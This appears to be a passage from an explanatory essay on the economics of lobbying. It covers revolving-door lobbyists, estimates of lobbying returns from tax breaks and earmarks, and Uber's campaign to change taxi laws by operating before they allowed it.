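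People who move from government jobs into lobbying, through the "revolving door", already have such relationships. They accounted for about 42 percent of lobbyists at US lobbying firms between 1998 and 2008 and for 56 percent of the revenue, according to *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2010). Their larger share of the revenue could be because they know the right people or because they are better at the work.

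Blanes i Vidal and colleagues separated the two explanations by studying what happened to former congressional staffers working as lobbyists when the politician they had worked for left office. At that point, the lobbyist loses a connection but keeps their skills. The researchers compared these lobbyists' revenue in six-month periods with that of former staffers whose old bosses belonged to the same party and chamber and were still serving. The study included 88 lobbyists who lost a connection to a senator and 145 who lost one to a member of the House.

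When a senator left office, lobbyists who had worked for that senator saw their revenue fall by 24 percent, or about $182,000 a year for the median former staffer. This figure covers contracts the lobbyist worked on, often with colleagues, so the loss of personal income may be smaller. Revenue had not been falling beforehand, and three years later it was still down by about 20 percent. The drop was 36 percent if the senator had sat on the Finance Committee and 31 percent for the Appropriations Committee, both of which handle large sums of public money. For House members, the average effect was too small to distinguish from zero, but lobbyists who lost a member of the tax-writing Ways and Means Committee saw their revenue fall by 35 percent. In the published version, Blanes i Vidal and colleagues (2012) also report that the drop was larger for more senior politicians.

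This is strong evidence that clients pay for connections. Bombardini and Trebbi object that senators may retire when their party is in decline, which would hurt their former staff anyway, but the comparison within parties deals with much of that problem. It is less clear what lobbyists use the connection for. A lobbyist who mostly did free work for a friendly senator would also lose business when the senator left. The study also did not measure whether clients got the policies they wanted.

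Bertrand and colleagues used a different test, which looks at what lobbyists do when a politician changes committees. If a congressman moves from a health committee to a defence committee, a lobbyist who sells expertise should keep working on health, while one who sells access should follow the congressman to defence. The researchers studied about 37,000 federal lobbyists active between 1999 and 2008, and counted a lobbyist as connected to a politician if the lobbyist had personally donated to that politician's campaign. This measure misses many real ties. Only 38.6 percent of the 127 lobbyists with relatives in Congress had donated to those relatives.

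Lobbyists tended to follow politicians to new issues. After allowing for the issues each lobbyist and politician already shared and for the fixed characteristics of both people, connected lobbyists took up about three more of the politicians' new issues per hundred pairs than unconnected lobbyists did. This effect is statistically clear but small, which may be partly because connection was measured imperfectly.

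Expertise mattered too. Politicians mostly had ties to lobbyists of their own party, but they crossed party lines more often for specialists, as one would expect if they wanted information from both sides. Lobbyists associated with a party earned more when it was in power, but specialists did not earn more when their subject became prominent in Congress, because other lobbyists moved into it. Bertrand and colleagues conclude that lobbyists need both expertise and connections, and that connections are scarcer.

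The balance may differ in other political systems. The economist Ross Hickey found that only 6 percent of Canadian lobbyists tended to follow ministers to new posts. Bombardini and Trebbi think this may reflect the greater importance of parties in a parliamentary system.

A well-connected lobbyist may also have to turn clients away. Bombardini and Trebbi describe a study of 219 lobbyists for foreign interests, who must disclose which members of Congress they contact. Lobbyists were more likely to contact politicians who shared their views. But among those who made contact, the ones closest to a politician brought fewer clients, which the study attributes to lobbyists screening cases to keep the politician's trust. If so, access and information are hard to separate, because the client is partly paying for the lobbyist's willingness to vouch for the case.

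### Public comments on agency rules

Agencies write many of the rules that technology firms care about, and part of the debate over them is public. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, a US federal agency must publish a proposed rule, invite public comments and address them when it writes the final version.

On 31 December 2019, the FAA proposed that most drones should report their identity and position over the internet to a private tracking service. It received about 53,000 comments, many of them from hobbyists. Critics pointed out that some places have no mobile coverage, that owners would have to pay for subscriptions, and that a record of everyone's flights would threaten privacy. DJI, the largest drone maker, opposed the internet requirement, while Wing, a drone delivery company owned by Google's parent company, supported identifying drones over a network.

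The final rule, which the FAA published in January 2021, dropped the internet requirement. Drones would instead broadcast the information by radio to anyone nearby, and owners could attach a broadcasting device to an older model. The critics won their main point, but the comments may not have been decisive. The FAA explained that companies helping it design the network had also run into technical problems it had not foreseen.

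Businesses generally seem to get more of what they want than other commenters. According to Bombardini and Trebbi, Jason and Susan Yackee (2006) examined comments on 40 rules from four agencies and found that the agencies tended to make the changes businesses wanted. This could be favouritism, or it could be because companies' lawyers send agencies data and replacement wording, while members of the public send opinions.

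Companies can also benefit from other people's comments. Bertrand, Hackinen and colleagues used software to compare the wording of comments sent to 150 federal agencies. Soon after a company gave money to a non-profit, the non-profit's comments became more like the company's. When the two commented on the same rule, the agency's discussion of the final version was also closer to what the company had written. This doesn't prove that the donations changed any rules, since a company may give to groups that are about to agree with it anyway. But an official who doesn't know about the donation may mistake the non-profit's comment for independent support of the company's position, in which case the non-profit plays the part of Yandle's Baptists, even if it doesn't mean to.

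### The skills a lobbyist needs

Political work of this kind draws on five main skills:

- Drafting. A lobbyist has to turn what a client wants into an amendment, a comment or a speech that an official can use with little extra work. This takes a detailed knowledge of existing law, because a change of a few words in the right definition may be enough.
- Forecasting votes. The lobbyist needs to know who will support a measure, who might switch and what would persuade them. It also helps to predict which bill will pass. Only 8 percent of the energy policies in Kang's study became law, and some did so after the bill that first contained them had failed and Congress had moved them to another.
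- Persuasion. The same exemption may appeal to one senator because of a factory in her state and to another because he dislikes regulation. The lobbyist must find the argument that matters to each of them and keep it accurate enough to survive checking.
- Relationships. Officials have to trust the lobbyist before they will rely on a claim or a draft. That trust takes time to build, and much of its value disappears when the official leaves.
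- Coalition building. A lobbyist looks for groups that want the same result for different reasons, and negotiates a text that all of them can support. A firm with few employees and no local voters may depend on this skill more than any other.

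## What lobbying returns to the firms that pay for it

Companies lobby because they expect to gain more than they spend. The best-known estimate of the gain comes from a 2004 US tax break, which saved the firms that lobbied for it about $220 for every dollar they spent on lobbying. Researchers studying other decisions have estimated returns of a few dollars per dollar spent, less than a dollar, or nothing. The estimates differ largely because it is hard to tell how much of a firm's gain its lobbying caused.

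### The 2004 tax holiday

In 2004, US corporations owed American tax on their worldwide profits but could delay paying it on foreign profits until they brought the money home. Many had built up large sums abroad. The American Jobs Creation Act gave them one chance to bring this money back at a tax rate of no more than 5.25 percent instead of 35 percent.

Economists rarely know what a law was worth to a particular company, but they could work it out for the Act because firms had to report in their audited accounts how much they brought home under it. Alexander, Mazza and Scholz (2009) used these reports in *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures* to calculate the return on lobbying. Their sample covered 476 listed firms that brought back more than $298 billion, according to a University of Kansas release, *Tax lobbying provides 22,000 percent return to multinational firms, KU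 researchers find* (2009). They identified 93 firms that had lobbied, according to a blog post quoting the paper, *$283M Lobbying Cost; $62B Benefit; ROI = 22,000%* (2009). These firms spent $282.7 million on lobbying and saved $62.5 billion in tax, or $221 for each dollar spent. The drug company Eli Lilly alone spent $8.52 million and saved more than $2 billion.

This calculation gives the return to lobbying only if the firms would have saved nothing without it, and the history of the Act makes that doubtful. Chen, Gunny and Ramanna (2014), in *Return on political investment in the American Jobs Creation Act of 2004*, explain that the World Trade Organization had ruled an American export subsidy illegal. Congress expected to save about $50 billion by repealing it, an election was approaching, and by the summer of 2004 legislators were ready to pass some kind of corporate tax cut. Exporters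 with little money abroad lobbied for tax breaks for manufacturing at home, while a coalition of more than fifty multinationals, including Apple, Intel and Hewlett-Packard, lobbied for the holiday. The Act gave both groups a tax cut. The multinationals' lobbying may well have put the holiday into the Act, but the timing was favorable.

The $62.5 billion also seems to overstate what the firms gained. It is roughly the difference between tax at 35 percent and tax at 5.25 percent on the money they brought home. But a company facing the full rate could have left its money abroad and kept paying nothing. Its gain was therefore the value of being able to use the cash in the United States, minus the 5.25 percent tax.

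Firms could also benefit without lobbying. About 30 percent of the money belonged to firms that Alexander and colleagues did not identify as lobbying. Those firms saved about $27 billion, calculated by the same method.

Chen and colleagues tried to estimate the tax savings from additional lobbying. They measured how much each firm's political spending rose in 2003 and 2004 compared with the previous two years, and predicted that rise partly from the ideology of the member of Congress to whom the firm had historically given the most. They reasoned that a firm with a conservative ally can win a tax cut with less effort, and that the ally's ideology has no direct effect on how much money the firm brings home. For the median firm, an extra $1 million of predicted lobbying was associated with $32.35 million in tax savings, about a seventh of the earlier ratio. They consider even this an upper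 bound, because spending in earlier years may have helped. The same method gives about $156 in tax savings per dollar of campaign contributions. Firms often use contributions alongside lobbying, so neither figure isolates the effect of one kind of spending.

The $32 is hard to interpret as a return on one firm's own lobbying, because every company paid the same low rate however much it had lobbied. A firm's savings depended on how much money it held abroad, and firms with more money abroad had more reason to lobby. Chen and colleagues designed their method to remove this problem, but it fails if firms with conservative allies held more or less money abroad for some other reason, such as their industry.

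Mazza, one of the researchers behind the $220 figure, told The Christian Science Monitor (2009) that nobody knows whether such a return is normal, because the direct benefit of lobbying is usually impossible to estimate.

### The average dollar and the next dollar

A firm deciding whether to lobby more needs to know how much the next dollar spent will return. This marginal return can be close to zero even when the average return is enormous.

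Suppose a coalition wants a tax break worth $2.2 billion to its members. Congress is already looking for a tax to cut, so the break has a 50 percent chance of passing without lobbying. The first few million dollars pay for the most useful work, such as drafting the text and getting it to the right committee. Later spending goes mostly to meetings with legislators who have already made up their minds.

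| Total spending | Chance of passing | Expected tax saving | Gain per dollar since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 50% | $1,100 million | – |
| $5 million | 59% | $1,298 million | $39.60 |
| $9 million | 59.999% | $1,319.98 million | $5.49 |
| $10 million | 60% | $1,320 million | $0.02 |

The coalition spends $10 million on lobbying, and the tax break, worth $2.2 billion, passes. Dividing the second figure by the first gives a ratio of 220 to 1. But the lobbying raises the chance of passage by only 10 percentage points, which is worth $220 million, so the average return is 22 to 1. The last $1 million of spending adds only $20,000 in expected value.

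Olson's problem of collective action applies here too, because a single member has to share whatever its spending achieves. A company with a twentieth of the stake would gain $1.98 for each dollar it put into the first $5 million, but only 27 cents for each dollar of the next $4 million. If it spent nothing and the break passed anyway, it would still save $110 million.

In practice, returns probably fall as a firm lobbies more. A legislator has little time and wants a particular piece of information, so once that information has persuaded her, further lobbying is likely to achieve nothing, as de Figueiredo and Richter note.

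Campaigners still often compare what firms spend on lobbying with what they gain. Oxfam America's *Why does the lobbyist cross the road?* cites a return of 77,500 percent for the drug industry and argues that lobbying would be a magnificent investment even if such figures were wrong by orders of magnitude. That doesn't follow, because the next dollar could be wasted even if the average return were correct. Public Citizen's *The Current Price of Zero* compares the tax savings of 88 companies with the nearly $852 million they spent on lobbying and campaign contributions from the 2020 to the 2024 election cycle. The comparison shows who spends the money, but it doesn't test how much of the savings the spending produced.

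### Earmarks for universities and towns

Earmarks are sums that Congress writes into spending bills for named projects. They suit research on the returns to lobbying because each has a recipient and an amount. Universities are especially good subjects because US law bars most of them from funding candidates or organising their members politically, so lobbying is almost their only political tool.

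*Academic Earmarks and the Returns to Lobbying* (de Figueiredo and Silverman, 2002) covers 2,382 colleges and universities from 1997 to 1999. In years when a university lobbied, it spent an average of $125,726 on lobbying and received an average of $1.92 million in earmarks, or about $15 per dollar spent. Some of that ratio may come from selection bias, because a university that expects a large earmark has more reason to hire a lobbyist and might have received much of the money anyway.

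To estimate how lobbying affects earmarks, de Figueiredo and Silverman needed something that changes how much a university lobbies but doesn't otherwise affect its earmarks. They used the overhead rate, the extra percentage a university may charge the government on research grants to cover its running costs. They argued that a higher rate leads a university to spend more on lobbying. Government agencies negotiate the rate with each university, and the members of Congress who hand out earmarks have no say in it. They therefore looked only at the variation in lobbying that the overhead rate predicted.

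In most of their estimates, the return per dollar spent on lobbying was $20 to $36 for a university whose representative sat on the House Appropriations Committee, and $11 to $17 for one with a senator on the Senate counterpart. For a university with neither, the return was statistically indistinguishable from zero. This pattern supports a causal reading, because lobbying can win an earmark only if an ally is in a position to supply one. It also fits the subsidy model, in which lobbying helps a willing legislator do more.

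Raw figures can hide this. As a group, universities without a senator on the committee received more than $15 in earmarks for each dollar they spent on lobbying, although some of them had not lobbied. When North Carolina lost its seat on the Senate committee after the 1998 election, its universities lobbied much more and their earmarks fell by half, which could be misread as evidence that lobbying reduces earmarks.

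In the published version, de Figueiredo and Silverman (2006) estimate that a 10 percent increase in lobbying raises earmarks by 2.8 percent for a university with a representative on the House committee and by 3.5 percent for one with a senator on the Senate committee. For the average lobbying university in the 2002 paper, that would mean spending about $12,600 more to gain between $54,000 and $67,000. Each additional dollar would therefore return roughly $4 to $5, compared with an average return of $15 per dollar. The 2002 data were even consistent with these universities lobbying up to the point where another dollar would return only a dollar.

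Before Congress banned earmarks in 2011, towns and counties also hired lobbyists to win them. Treasure Island, Florida, paid a lobbying firm $5,000 a month and received more than $1.5 million for sewers and other infrastructure. A newspaper calculated that 44 local governments using the same firm had gained $18.41 for each dollar they spent. *The Returns to Lobbying*, from the Institute for the Study of Free Enterprise, includes both examples and summarizes a study that tried to separate the effect of lobbying from differences between those who lobby and those who don't.

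*The Returns to Lobbying* uses house prices, which rose and then crashed during the period studied, to estimate what local governments gain from lobbying. Local governments depend on property taxes, so those facing falling prices had more reason to seek federal money, and they did lobby more. In an early summary of the study, local governments that lobbied received $5 for each additional dollar they spent on it. But spending another $1,527 raised the chance of getting any earmark only slightly, an increase worth about $964. The published abstract reports no evidence that lobbying brought in more earmark money overall. Among governments that received an earmark, those that lobbied got larger ones.

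The overall result deserves more weight than the result for winners, because a town deciding whether to hire a lobbyist doesn't know whether it will win. House prices are an imperfect tool, because Congress may have sent extra money to places where prices had collapsed. But that would make lobbying look more effective than it was, and the study still found no overall effect.

### Lower taxes

All firms want to pay less tax, so tax is a natural place to look for returns from lobbying. *Lobbying and Taxes* (Richter, Samphantharak and Timmons, 2009) examined US firms with publicly available accounts. Firms that spent more on lobbying one year paid a smaller share of their profits in tax the next. For the average firm that lobbied, a 1 percent increase in lobbying spending appeared to lower this effective tax rate by between 0.5 and 1.6 percentage points.

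An effect that large can't hold for big increases in lobbying. De Figueiredo and Richter quote the study's figure as 1.07 points per 1 percent increase in lobbying, and at that rate a firm could eliminate a 35 percent tax rate by lobbying a third more. The direction of the effect is more believable than its size. Richter and colleagues also checked for selection bias by modelling which firms choose to lobby, partly based on their available cash, and the result held. Their check cannot rule out that firms which already lobby spend more when a tax break is within reach. For example, a firm that raised its spending in 2004 because Congress was about to cut its taxes would produce the same pattern.

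Chirinko and Wilson, in *Can Lower Tax Rates Be Bought?*, studied campaign contributions rather than lobbying. Using data on 48 US states, they estimated that a dollar of business contributions was worth about $6.65 in lower state corporate taxes. A firm that gives a dollar should not expect to receive all of the $6.65, because a state tax rate also applies to firms that gave nothing.

### Bills that pass and bills that don't

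Firms choose which bills to lobby on, and this choice can make lobbying look far more powerful than it is. According to Bombardini and Trebbi, Congress enacted about 1 percent of the energy policies in Kang's study on which nobody lobbied, and 24 percent of those on which two or more groups did. Lobbying may explain some of the gap, but groups also have good reason to save their money for policies that might pass, whether they support or oppose them.

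*Lobbying can have a small effect on policy enactment* (Kang, 2015) uses a model to estimate that lobbying changed a policy's chance of becoming law by an average of 0.05 percentage points, but that the average return on lobbying was 137 to 152 percent.

Both can be true because so much money was at stake. The policies were worth more than $400 billion in total to the major oil companies, which spent $160 million on lobbying. Raising the chance of winning $400 billion by 0.05 percentage points is worth $200 million. This calculation is crude, since both the effect and the value vary from one policy to another, but it suggests that Kang's percentages mean about $1.40 to $1.50 back for each dollar spent. That would be a decent investment, but far below 220 to 1.

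Bombardini and Trebbi think such a small effect, which remains small even when nobody lobbies on the other side, may mean the model doesn't describe the process properly. They have similar doubts about the high value the model puts on the average policy. Kang adds that lobbying may matter more earlier, when legislators decide which policies to consider.

Opposing campaigns also hide each other's effects. Suppose a firm would gain $200 million from a bill and a rival would lose the same amount. The firm spends $5 million and raises the bill's chance of passing from 50 to 55 percent, and the rival spends $5 million and brings it back to 50. A study that looked only at the result would put the return at zero. Yet each firm was right to spend its $5 million, because staying out would have cost it $10 million on average.

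In *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), the political scientist Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues studied 98 randomly chosen issues before Congress and nearly 2,200 people and groups who worked on them, then checked the outcomes up to four years later. Most campaigns to change policy failed, and differences in resources explained less than 5 percent of the difference between success and failure. One likely reason, according to De Figueiredo and Richter, is that each side was usually a mix of companies, citizen groups and government bodies, with about as much to spend as the other.

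This is good evidence that the richer side can't simply buy a policy, but weaker evidence that money doesn't matter, because a side that stopped spending might have lost. Policies usually stayed as they were, which favours whoever is defending existing law. A company that profits from a current rule may therefore get everything it wanted from a campaign that produces no visible change.

### Why so few firms lobby

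If lobbying returned $220, or even $32, for each extra dollar, far more companies should be doing it. The economist Gordon Tullock raised this puzzle in 1972, and Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder took it up again in 2003 in *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* In 2000, for example, the American farm programme provided $22 billion in subsidies, while farm businesses' political committees had given less than $3.7 million in campaign contributions, or about $1 for every $6,000 in subsidies.

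Bombardini and Trebbi argue that this leaves out most of what the farm lobby had to offer, which was about 4 million voters. They estimate that winning a vote through campaign spending costs between $200 and $400. At $400 each, those votes were worth $1.6 billion to politicians. Adding that to the contributions reduces the ratio to $13.70. A technology start-up with the same $3.7 million and only a few hundred employees shouldn't expect the farm lobby's results.

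Spending on lobbying can be small even when the stakes are huge. Bloomberg Government's *Lobby Giants Cash in on Trump Tax Bill as Brownstein Hits Record* (2025) reports that Brownstein Hyatt Farber Schreck, one of Washington's top lobbying firms, had its best quarter ever, with revenue of $18.5 million, while Congress was finishing that year's tax act.

The cost of getting started keeps some firms out. William Kerr, William Lincoln and Prachi Mishra found that 92 percent of listed firms that lobby in one year also lobby in the next, which they attribute largely to the cost of setting up. A company has to find lobbyists, learn how a committee works and get to know its members before it gains anything. If this costs $600,000 and lobbying then brings in a net $200,000 a year, the company needs three years to break even. Local governments follow a similar pattern. A county that lobbied one year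 had an 82 percent chance of lobbying the next, and governments in only 19 percent of county areas lobbied at all between 2001 and 2014.

Kerr and his colleagues tested this explanation by studying lobbying over H-1B visas, which employers use to hire skilled foreign workers and which matter greatly to technology companies. When the yearly limit on these visas fell sharply in 2004, the firms that responded were mainly those already lobbying, and few others started. This is what one would expect if the main obstacle were the cost of starting to lobby.

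Entry costs don't explain why firms that already lobby don't spend much more. The most likely reason is that spending another dollar on lobbying would bring in little, as in the worked example.

Federico Huneeus and In Song Kim, cited by Bombardini and Trebbi, found that 766 of 7,646 listed US firms lobbied in 2017, about one in ten. The firms that lobbied had almost four times the sales of the others. The count excludes companies that act only through a trade association, because associations report their lobbying but members don't generally have to report their dues. Associations account for less than a quarter of lobbying spending, so the omission would affect the number of firms involved more than the amount spent.

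The one-in-ten figure covers all industries, and the share among technology firms depends partly on which companies count as technology firms. Size probably matters at least as much as industry. Google's parent, Alphabet, was among the largest corporate spenders on federal lobbying in 2018, and the coalition for the 2004 tax holiday included several of the biggest computer companies. Most start-ups are not publicly traded, so these counts leave them out. If they follow the same pattern, very few lobby on their own behalf.

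### Lobbying and business success

A political gain may not make a business grow. Pfizer brought home $37 billion under the 2004 tax holiday, more than any other company. It announced thousands of layoffs in 2005 and bought back more than $17 billion of its own shares between 2004 and 2006, according to the Center for Public Integrity (2011). Chen and colleagues cite research showing that each extra dollar a firm brought home was associated with a 60 to 92 cent increase in payments to shareholders. The holiday may have served Pfizer's owners very well, but it is poor evidence that lobbying helped the company develop or sell products.

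Michael Hadani and Douglas Schuler's *In Search of El Dorado* (2013) examined whether political investment affected the overall performance of 943 large US firms from 1998 to 2008. Firms that invested more in politics had lower market performance, except in regulated industries, where they had higher market performance. Heavy spending over many years also went with worse accounting results. Hadani and Schuler suggest that managers may not always spend on politics for their shareholders' benefit. The results could also mean that companies turn to politics when business is going badly, as local governments did when house prices fell. Selection bias can therefore make lobbying look either better or worse than it is.

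Huneeus and Kim reached a much more favourable estimate, that a 10 percent increase in lobbying raises revenue by 3 percent. They used changes in the committee assignments of senators from a company's home state, which can make its lobbying more or less productive for reasons the company doesn't control. For a company with $5 billion in sales and a lobbying budget of $1 million, an extra $100,000 of lobbying would bring in $150 million in revenue. It is hard to believe that so many managers would overlook an opportunity of that size, so the estimate raises the same puzzle as the 2004 ratio.

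Investors seem to value political ties. In May 2001, Senator James Jeffords left the Republican Party, which gave the Democrats control of the Senate. The economist Seema Jayachandran found that share prices then did worse at companies whose political donations had favoured the Republicans. The companies' products had not changed and few had expected the switch, so this is relatively strong evidence that a connection to the party in power adds to a firm's value.

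Connections may also help a firm grow without making it more productive. *Connecting to Power* (2023), by Ufuk Akcigit, Salomé Baslandze and Francesca Lotti, covers Italian firms from 1993 to 2014 and counts a firm as connected if it employed a local politician. Connected firms were more likely to survive, and their revenue and workforce grew faster, but their productivity did not. To check that the connection was responsible, the researchers compared firms whose politicians had narrowly won local elections with firms whose politicians had narrowly lost. Chance plays a large part in close elections, so the two groups of firms should have been similar beforehand. The comparison supported the main findings.

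Market leaders in their data were much more likely than other firms to have political connections and much less likely to innovate. A company might stop innovating because its connections protect it, or it might seek protection because it has run out of ideas. Either way, newer competitors can suffer. Huneeus and Kim estimate that federal lobbying lowers US productivity by 22 percent, and they attribute about two-fifths of the loss to more productive firms never entering the market. The estimate depends heavily on their model, but a new technology company has reason to worry about lobbying that keeps productive firms out.

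These studies suggest that lobbying sometimes benefits a firm, particularly when the firm has a large stake and an ally with the power to act, but not that it is a general cause of business success. Large, profitable companies lobby more than others, and much of their advantage existed before they hired a lobbyist. Almost all the evidence also comes from established organisations seeking a lower tax, a grant or a better version of a bill. A venture that cannot legally operate is in a different position, because one rule change may be worth as much as the whole company.

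## Uber and the strategy of entering a market before the law allows it

Uber runs a smartphone app that connects passengers with nearby drivers, and it keeps a share of each fare. When it started, nearly every sizeable American city regulated taxis. Cities usually required a cab to have a special licence or medallion, which they issued in very limited numbers, and often made it charge by a fixed formula. Uber's drivers used their own cars without medallions, and an algorithm set their fares according to supply and demand. Uber needed cities to exempt its drivers or write new rules for them, since slightly better taxi rules would have helped it little. It began carrying passengers before cities had done either.

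### A business plan that includes changing the law

Uber is the best-known example of what Pollman and Barry (2017), in *Regulatory Entrepreneurship*, call a regulatory entrepreneur, a company that makes changing the law a significant part of its business plan. Barry and Pollman's *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (2016), an earlier draft of the article, explains how this differs from ordinary lobbying. American carmakers have long lobbied against stricter fuel-efficiency standards, which would make their cars more expensive to build, but they did not start out planning to repeal a law against making cars. Banks that pushed against limits on where they could open branches were already profitable, and each concession let them grow a little more. Uber, by contrast, had no clearly legal version of its main service in many of the cities it entered.

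The strategy also differs from regulatory arbitrage, in which a firm restructures a deal to get lighter treatment under existing rules. For example, a lender that dislikes the rules on loans might buy an asset from the borrower and sell it back later at a higher price. The money moves as it would in a loan, but the law may treat the deal as two sales. The lender wants the rules to stay as they are, because new ones could cover such deals. Uber did something similar when it called itself a technology company rather than a taxi company. But it could not count on courts accepting that label forever, so it also worked to change the law.

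An established company can be a regulatory entrepreneur in one line of business and not in others. Google's search engine was plainly legal, but its self-driving cars needed states to allow them on the roads, and Google entered that business intending to persuade states to do so. The written law doesn't always have to change, because a regulator's credible promise not to enforce a rule helps the company as much as repeal would.

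### Starting without permission

Barry and Pollman describe three tactics that these companies added to conventional lobbying, all of which Uber used. The companies operate where the law is unclear or even against them, try to grow too big to ban, and mobilise their users.

Uber argued that it merely put passengers in touch with independent drivers, so taxi law did not cover it. *Lawbreaking as Lawmaking* (Michael Kang, 2024) notes that Uber sold basically the same service as a taxi company. Uber's argument had some force, since the people who wrote the old rules did not have smartphone apps in mind. Even when the argument was weak, it helped Uber keep adding customers while regulators and courts worked out whether the rules applied. In San Francisco, its first city, the company reportedly ignored an order from transport regulators to stop.

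Uber could often afford the penalties officials imposed. Uber and its rival Lyft paid about $4 million in fines in Miami-Dade County, Florida, which eventually legalised their services. In Paris, Uber paid its drivers' fines and kept advertising on the radio after a new law made its UberPop service illegal.

A fine of that size can be a reasonable business expense. Suppose a city would be worth $50 million to a ride company if the service became legal there, and two years of illegal operation would raise the chance of legalization from 30 to 60 percent. That increase is worth $15 million. If the company expects to pay $4 million in fines and lose $6 million on discounted rides, it still expects to gain $5 million. The risk of prison would change the calculation, because investors' money can't spare an executive from serving a sentence. Running an unlicensed money-transfer business is a felony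 in some states, and Barry and Pollman report that this made mobile-payment companies more cautious.

Uber's cheap rides were part of its political plan. The company usually took 20 percent of a fare, but in San Francisco and Los Angeles it cut fares by 25 percent and kept paying drivers their share of the old fare. On a ride that used to cost $10, the passenger paid $7.50 and the driver still received $8, so Uber lost 50 cents instead of earning $2. In 2015, news reports put its operating losses at $470 million on revenue of $410 million. Investors accepted such losses because they expected growth to pay off later, and they valued the company at more than $60 billion. A California legislator who had sponsored a bill to regulate Uber thought the company also wanted to grow so that it would become "the bully you didn't want to mess with".

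Slow enforcement made this growth possible. If a service gains 5,000 riders a month and 2 percent of them will write to the mayor when asked, a city that acts after two months will hear from 200 people, while one that takes 18 months will hear from 1,800.

### Riders as a lobby

By the end of 2014, Uber had shown in several states how quickly it could mobilize its riders to put pressure on regulators. When Virginia's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered it to stop operating, the company sent its Virginia users the contact details of the official responsible. Hundreds emailed within days, and the official spent a weekend replying. Uber also hired a team of lobbyists. Within 48 hours, the state's transportation secretary had told the department not to interfere with Uber's drivers. The lobbyists then submitted a draft temporary operating permit, and the state granted it several weeks later.

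The Illinois legislature passed a bill that would have restricted Uber's service. Uber put a notice in its app asking riders to sign a petition to the governor, and 25,000 people signed in the first hour. The governor vetoed the bill. Uber then used ordinary lobbying to stop the legislature from overriding the veto.

Uber used petitions and lobbyists together in both states, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. Officials could easily see the petitions, which probably made the lobbyists' requests harder to refuse. Lobbyists could also do things that angry riders couldn't, such as drafting a permit or counting votes in a legislature.

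The best-known of these fights was in New York, the country's largest taxi market. Over about 75 years, the city had raised its number of taxi medallions only from roughly 12,000 to 13,000. Uber added almost 12,000 cars in four years. In 2015, Mayor Bill de Blasio proposed capping the company's growth.

Uber offered free rides to passengers attending a protest at City Hall. It added a "de Blasio" button to its app that supposedly showed what the service would be like under the mayor's plan. The button always displayed a 25-minute wait and then led to a petition. City Hall received more than 20,000 emails in five days. In television advertisements, drivers said Uber had rescued them from unemployment or missed mortgage payments. The company said it would create 10,000 jobs in the city over the next year and accused the mayor of putting his donors in the taxi industry ahead of those jobs.

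The city dropped the proposal in July 2015. Early the next year, Barry and Pollman called this a victory "at least for the time being".

The campaign overcame a problem Mancur Olson identified, that large groups struggle to organise because each member has too little at stake. Uber had billions of dollars at stake, so it was willing to pay to organise its riders. Each rider only had to press a button, rather than find out about a proposal and write a letter. Riders were also defending a service they already used, which is easier to care about than one that a city has never allowed.

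Starting first also let Uber benefit from the bias towards existing policy that Frank Baumgartner and his colleagues found in Washington. That bias normally protects incumbents, but once thousands of people were using Uber every day, an official who enforced the old taxi law seemed to be the one making a change.

Riders had no way to check the forecast of 25-minute waits, and a figure that never varied can't have reflected conditions on each rider's street. City officials may have learned from the emails that many people valued Uber, but they learned very little about how a cap would affect waiting times.

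### Going around the city

A company that loses in one city can turn to others nearby. When Portland, Oregon, opposed Uber's entry in 2014, Uber began operating across the river in Vancouver, Washington, and then in several suburbs. "They basically forced their way into the market and surrounded us," Portland's mayor said. Uber had already used a one-day ice-cream delivery in Portland to collect the names of potential supporters. When it launched UberX there without approval, more than 7,000 people signed a petition in its favour within four hours.

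Uber started an unlicensed service in Philadelphia in 2014. The following year, a court ruled that the city's taxi regulations applied to it, but the company kept operating, at one point in violation of an injunction. In 2016, after Uber and Lyft petitioned the Pennsylvania legislature, the state changed the law to allow them.

Uber lost a 2016 vote in Austin, Texas, over the city's rules for ride services, but a state law pre-empted, or overrode, those rules in 2017. Pre-emption is valuable to a company that operates in many places because one law can settle disputes with every city in a state. It can also move a decision from a city where opponents have a majority to a legislature where they may not.

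In 2020, the dispute over whether Uber could treat its drivers as independent contractors rather than employees went directly to California's voters. They passed Proposition 22, which allowed it, and a court upheld the measure in 2024 after a legal challenge. By the time of the campaign, Uber was a large, established company defending the terms on which it hired its drivers, so the campaign had more in common with traditional corporate lobbying than the early fights over taxi licences did.

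Uber also sought influence privately. In 2014, it hired David Plouffe, who had worked for Barack Obama, and in 2015 it hired Rachel Whetstone, a former adviser to the British prime minister David Cameron. In 2022, journalists published the Uber Files, internal documents that made the company's access to politicians widely known.

Many governments eventually created a new legal category for Uber's business. *Institutionalized Disruption* (2016) points out that before Uber, it was fairly clear that someone who picked up fares all day in a private car had to follow local taxi rules. By 2016, Uber was operating in hundreds of cities, often under separate rules for "transportation network companies".

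The approach could backfire, though. In the Netherlands, Uber ran UberPop with drivers who had no taxi licence while trying to persuade the government to rewrite the taxi law. The ministry refused to treat Uber as a legitimate partner in drafting new rules while the illegal service continued. The government did not legalise UberPop, and Uber eventually shut it down.

### When the strategy is likely to work

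A software platform is well suited to this strategy because it can add users quickly at little cost and contacts them often. It may also know where they live, so it can direct each user's message to the right representative. An advertising agency that designs a separate campaign for every client has none of these advantages.

The mix of users matters too. Barry and Pollman cite the political scientist Martin Gilens, who found that policy is most likely to change when high earners support the change. But stories about people with less money tend to win more sympathy. Uber had both some riders who could pay extra to get home on a wet night and many drivers who needed the income.

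City and state rules are usually easier to change than national ones. A company can start in the friendliest places and come back to the others later, and getting noticed costs less. Two months before New York's 2013 mayoral election, all the candidates together had raised about $35 million, while the two main presidential campaigns of 2012 raised about $1 billion each. National law can change quickly, but it may take some luck. Federal Express began lobbying hard to deregulate air cargo in 1976 and succeeded in 1977, after its largest competitor had switched sides and with support from the head of its regulatory agency.

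Who enforces the law may matter most. A mayor who needs votes may hesitate to act against a popular company, but a competitor with the right to sue has no such reason to hold back. Michael Kang therefore expects the strategy to work only against government regulators. Taxi companies sued over Uber and Lyft, but courts dismissed most of their claims. Copyright owners had much stronger legal rights against the file-sharing service Napster, which lost in federal court and went bankrupt despite its large following.

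Start-ups also have less to lose than established firms when they openly defy a regulator. A profitable company risks its existing business and reputation, while a start-up may have no business unless the law changes. That helps explain why many of the best-known examples were young companies with rich investors.

### Tesla and the fantasy-sports companies

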